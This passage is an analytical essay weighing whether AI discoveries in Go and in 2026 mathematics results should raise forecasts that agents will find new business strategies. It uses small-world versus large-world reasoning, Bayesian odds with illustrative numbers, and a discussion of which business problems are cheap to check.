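A discovery in Go should barely change a forecast about business. Go suits machine discovery so well that agents would probably have found new moves there even if they could never find a new strategy in a market. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are more informative because mathematicians, like firms, have no fixed list of moves. But these discoveries are encouraging mainly for business problems whose answers are easy to check.

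### The case for expecting discoveries

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that agents will soon make discoveries far beyond games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write mostly about science, health and education, but their argument also covers business. It has four premises:

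- A search driven by rewards can find things that people have missed.
- Games show that this happens.
- Markets also supply rewards, such as sales and profit.
- Agents will soon be able to act in the real world and learn from the results for months or years.

If all four hold, agents should find new strategies in business too.

The argument for training with rewards is that imitation gives a model little pressure to go beyond the people it copies. A model scored by human judges also can't learn a strategy the judges undervalue. The commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake would have marked it down, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. Dharna and colleagues agree that reward-driven search can create new knowledge, and say it already does so outside games, citing data centers, fusion reactors and computer chips. But these are engineering problems, with no equivalent of a rival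 firm that might change its behavior to defeat a new strategy.

The weakest premise is that agents will learn from acting in the real world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems, where people have many goals that are hard to define. They expect newer agents to do so because they can use a computer much as people do and could keep learning over long periods. So even these optimists don't base their forecast on game results alone. The recent trials with real businesses barely test whether agents can learn this way, since an agent can't learn much about customers in three days.

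Silver and Sutton also point out that real-world trials take time. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI's self-improvement, but it would also slow business discoveries. An agent could save time by planning with a world model, a simulator it learns from its own experience. However, like other approximate simulators, the model would be least reliable for new strategies.

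Andrulis and colleagues were also optimistic in 2020, and attributed the shortage of superhuman strategies in real applications to distrust rather than "a lack of potential." They accepted that no discovery is guaranteed on any particular problem, but listed seven features that strategic problems share with complex video games, including hidden information, collaboration and a huge number of possible actions. Like the features in IMD's comparison of business with Dota 2, these make a problem hard without helping an agent to learn.

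They also say that a representative test of a strategy in real conditions is often impossible. If nobody can measure whether a strategy works, an agent has no such measurement to learn from. A lack of feedback probably explains some of what they attribute to distrust.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of rational choice under uncertainty, but he thought it would be "preposterous" to apply it outside a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains that a world is small if people can always consider in advance everything they might learn and how they would respond. A game is a small world almost by definition. Binmore's examples of large worlds in *Rational Decisions* include scientific discovery and macroeconomics.

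Firms face both kinds of problem. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer minimizing the tin in a can with one designing flight controls for aircraft. The can maker may be able to show that no other design uses less tin, but the aircraft maker can't list all the conditions its planes will meet. Many problems fall in between, and Binmore notes that Savage never made clear how complex or surprising a world has to be before it stops being small.

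A search that works in Go may not work in a market, because an agent that plans with a model can consider only the possibilities the model contains. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a village that wants to deepen its well. A careful study might count the cost of drilling and the effect of more water on local prices but overlook that the deeper well could drain water from neighboring villages, and more searching within that study would not reveal the problem.

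The best reply is that foresight is limited in chess too. Hammond points out that players and programs can examine only a small share of the possible continuations, and then have to estimate how good the position is. AlphaZero found new ideas this way, so discovery does not require foreseeing every outcome.

Hammond similarly recommends that people make real decisions with a limited model, include a rough value for whatever it leaves out, and enlarge the model before the next decision. An agent that keeps learning could do the same, but its estimates would be harder to test than those of a chess program, which can play millions of games to the end.

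Savage's warning also concerns claims to have worked out the rational choice. A new strategy only has to beat what firms do now. Large worlds may hold more undiscovered strategies than small ones, because nobody has been able to examine large worlds thoroughly.

### Misleading feedback and unknown rules

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* retells the story of a New York physician who was known for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The diagnoses kept coming true because the physician was spreading typhoid by hand from one patient to the next, so all that experience supported the wrong conclusion.

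Business experience can mislead in similar ways, which casts doubt on the premise that markets supply useful rewards. A manager who drops a new process after a bad first week will never learn whether it would have worked. Rawat describes another difficulty, which is that people's choices in ordinary economic records often correlate with hidden causes of the outcome. If our shopkeeper always raises her prices in December, her records will show high prices alongside high profits. An agent that doesn't know Christmas increases demand may then recommend high prices in February.

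Firms can fix some of this. Setting prices at random would separate the effect of price from the effect of Christmas, and a programmer can make an agent retry options that began badly. The psychologists who distinguished kind from wicked learning environments recommend building kind ones. In their experiments, people judged probabilities quite accurately after watching many simulated outcomes. Unlike those researchers, though, a retailer planning a new kind of store doesn't know the process it would need to simulate.

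Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, has a broader objection. His *Glossary* to *The Black Swan* defines the ludic fallacy as basing the study of chance on the narrow world of games and dice, when real life adds uncertainty about the rules themselves. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) describes a portfolio tied to British interest rates, in which close to 99% of the variation over 20 years came from the day the European Monetary System collapsed. An agent that had practiced on all the other days could have found a strategy that did very well on them but would have ruined its owner on the day of the collapse.

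This is a good reason to distrust games as a guide to finance, but it applies much less to a grocer's milk orders. Taleb accepts that statistical methods work well where no single event can dominate the total, even for fairly complicated decisions. He also favors limiting losses while staying exposed to lucky accidents, which a firm could do by letting an agent run many small experiments, each with a capped loss.

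### From 5% to 5.9%

A forecaster can treat a game result as a change in odds. Take the hypothesis that within five years an agent will find an effective strategy that specialists in some trade, such as selling flowers, do not know. Suppose the forecaster starts by giving this a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds by

(chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

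Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis starts with a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, and that a discovery in Go was 95% likely if it is true and 80% likely if it is false. The 80% is high because the conditions in Go favored discovery whatever happens in the flower trade. The odds are multiplied by 95/80, or about 1.19, which makes them 1.19 to 19 and raises the chance to 5.9%.

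| Evidence | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Forecast afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A discovery in Go | 95% | 80% | 5.9% |
| A discovery in a game with hidden cards and several players | 95% | 40% | 11% |
| A discovery in a similar trade, confirmed by a field experiment | 60% | 5% | 39% |

A game's resemblance to the business matters because it lowers the figure in the third column. If hidden information and unpredictable rivals would make agents fail in the flower trade, they would probably also make agents fail in a game with the same features. Success in such a game is therefore evidence that agents can overcome these obstacles. Go doesn't have them, so success there doesn't provide that evidence.

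How much a result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, regardless of how famous it is. A little-known trial in a chain of bakeries could therefore justify a much larger change than the best-known move in the history of Go, even though the bakery result is less likely than the Go move when the hypothesis is true.

Pluribus, the six-player poker program, comes closest to the example with hidden cards. But the evidence that its donk bets were a real discovery is weak, so Pluribus doesn't justify raising the forecast all the way to 11%.

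Adding results from similar games doesn't change the forecast much either. Ten discoveries like the one in Go would together raise it to 23% if they were independent evidence, but they aren't, because board games all have an exact simulator, easy practice and a clear winner. Someone who already knows about Go should expect much the same in chess, so the chess result adds very little.

### Counting only the successes

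People usually hear about the games where agents discovered something, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose agents have seriously attempted 20 games, each with a 40% chance of producing a discovery if the hypothesis about the flower trade is true and a 20% chance if it is false. For simplicity, suppose also that the games are independent.

| What the forecaster learns | Forecast, starting from 5% |
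| --- | --- |
| At least one of the 20 games produced a discovery | 5.1% |
| Exactly 8 of the 20 did | 30% |
| Exactly 4 of the 20 did | 0.8% |

With 20 attempts, at least one success is almost certain whether or not the hypothesis is true, so learning that there was one should barely change the forecast. The total number of successes is much more informative, and it can lower the forecast. In this example, four discoveries are about what one would expect if the hypothesis were false, even though they would sound impressive.

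Dharna and colleagues' collection has the same limitation. They chose its 26 anecdotes, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers, because the behavior was surprising. The collection is good evidence that machines can surprise experts, but it can't show how often they do. Journalists make a similar mistake when they study only successful businesses to learn why businesses succeed.

The published business record is selective too. In a fairer test, researchers would name a set of trades in advance, give agents the same chance in each, and report every result.

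### What mathematics adds

Go has a fixed set of moves, and its strategies are easy to test because anyone can play one and see who wins. Either feature might explain the discoveries made in Go, so results from Go can't show which one matters.

Mathematics shares with closed games only an easy way to check results. A mathematician can introduce a new object, borrow a method from another field or attack a different problem first, and nobody can list these options in advance. Yet AI has made major discoveries in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

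By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture claimed that if a polynomial formula turns one list of numbers into another of the same length and passes a certain test, another polynomial formula can reverse it. Checking a counterexample means confirming that the formula passes the test and gives the same output for two different inputs. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

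These examples are less subject to selection bias than a strategy that became famous because it worked. Both problems were well known long before a machine solved them, so they weren't judged difficult only in hindsight. But we still can't tell from published successes how many other problems the same models failed to solve.

Mathematics resembles a closed game in that a formal proof must follow fixed rules, which lets a program check each step. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, relied on this checking. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with such a program. But the rules for checking a proof don't limit which ideas may go into it, so the search for proofs can be open-ended as long as the test is fixed.

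Comparing the cases supports the idea that the check matters more than the fixed set of moves.

| Problem | Fixed set of moves? | Cheap check? | New strategy or idea? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video compression | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Diplomacy against people | Yes | No | Perhaps, while opponents keep their habits |
| Mathematics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing ordering formulas | No | Yes, in simulation | Probably, in simulation |
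| Starting a company | No | No | None so far |

Machines found something new in three of the four problems where answers were easy to check, but didn't clearly do so in either of the other two. Whether the moves were fixed made little difference. Six cases chosen with hindsight can't prove much, but mathematics is a strong counterexample to the view that machines discover things only in closed games.

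Video compression shows that an easy check isn't enough if the agent has little room to invent. If brute force would not have found the Jacobian counterexample, the model that found it also needed to be good at guessing where to look. Models can learn this judgment from centuries of published mathematics, but firms publish much less about what they have tried and why it failed.

Unlike a mathematical result, which stays true after everyone has read it, a business strategy may also stop working once rivals copy it or learn to counter it. A firm may therefore have to check every year whether its strategy still works.

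### Which business problems are cheap to check?

The discoveries in mathematics should raise some business forecasts much more than others. Suppose the probability of those discoveries was 90% if agents will find a new way to plan delivery routes, and 30% if they won't. A 5% forecast that agents will find one then rises to 14%. For long-term pricing, the probabilities might be 90% and 75%, because success at proofs is weak evidence about customers, and a 5% forecast rises only to 5.9%. These numbers are invented too, but the two cases do differ in how people can test the answers.

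Problems are easiest to check when nobody reacts to the answer. A computer can quickly measure the length of a delivery route, the steel wasted when a factory cuts parts from a sheet, or the running time of a program. The can maker's problem is also of this kind. Stock orders are almost as easy to check if the firm has good records of demand and its suppliers behave as usual.

An improvement to an advertisement or web page is easy to test if it is large. Suppose 4% of visitors to a site buy something. To detect a rise to 5% reliably, the owner needs about 7,000 visitors for each version of the page. Detecting a rise to 4.04% takes nearly 4 million for each. A small online shop can therefore detect only large improvements. The test also counts only immediate purchases, so a page that tricks people into buying may pass even if the shop later loses them as customers.

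Long-term pricing, new products and entry into new markets are hard to test. A trial can take a year, cost a lot of money and change what customers expect, so the firm can't simply go back and try something else. A large firm can test some of these decisions faster. A chain with 400 similar stores could try 20 pricing strategies at once, each in 20 stores, and compare them after a year. Our shopkeeper, with one shop, would need 20 years to try them all.
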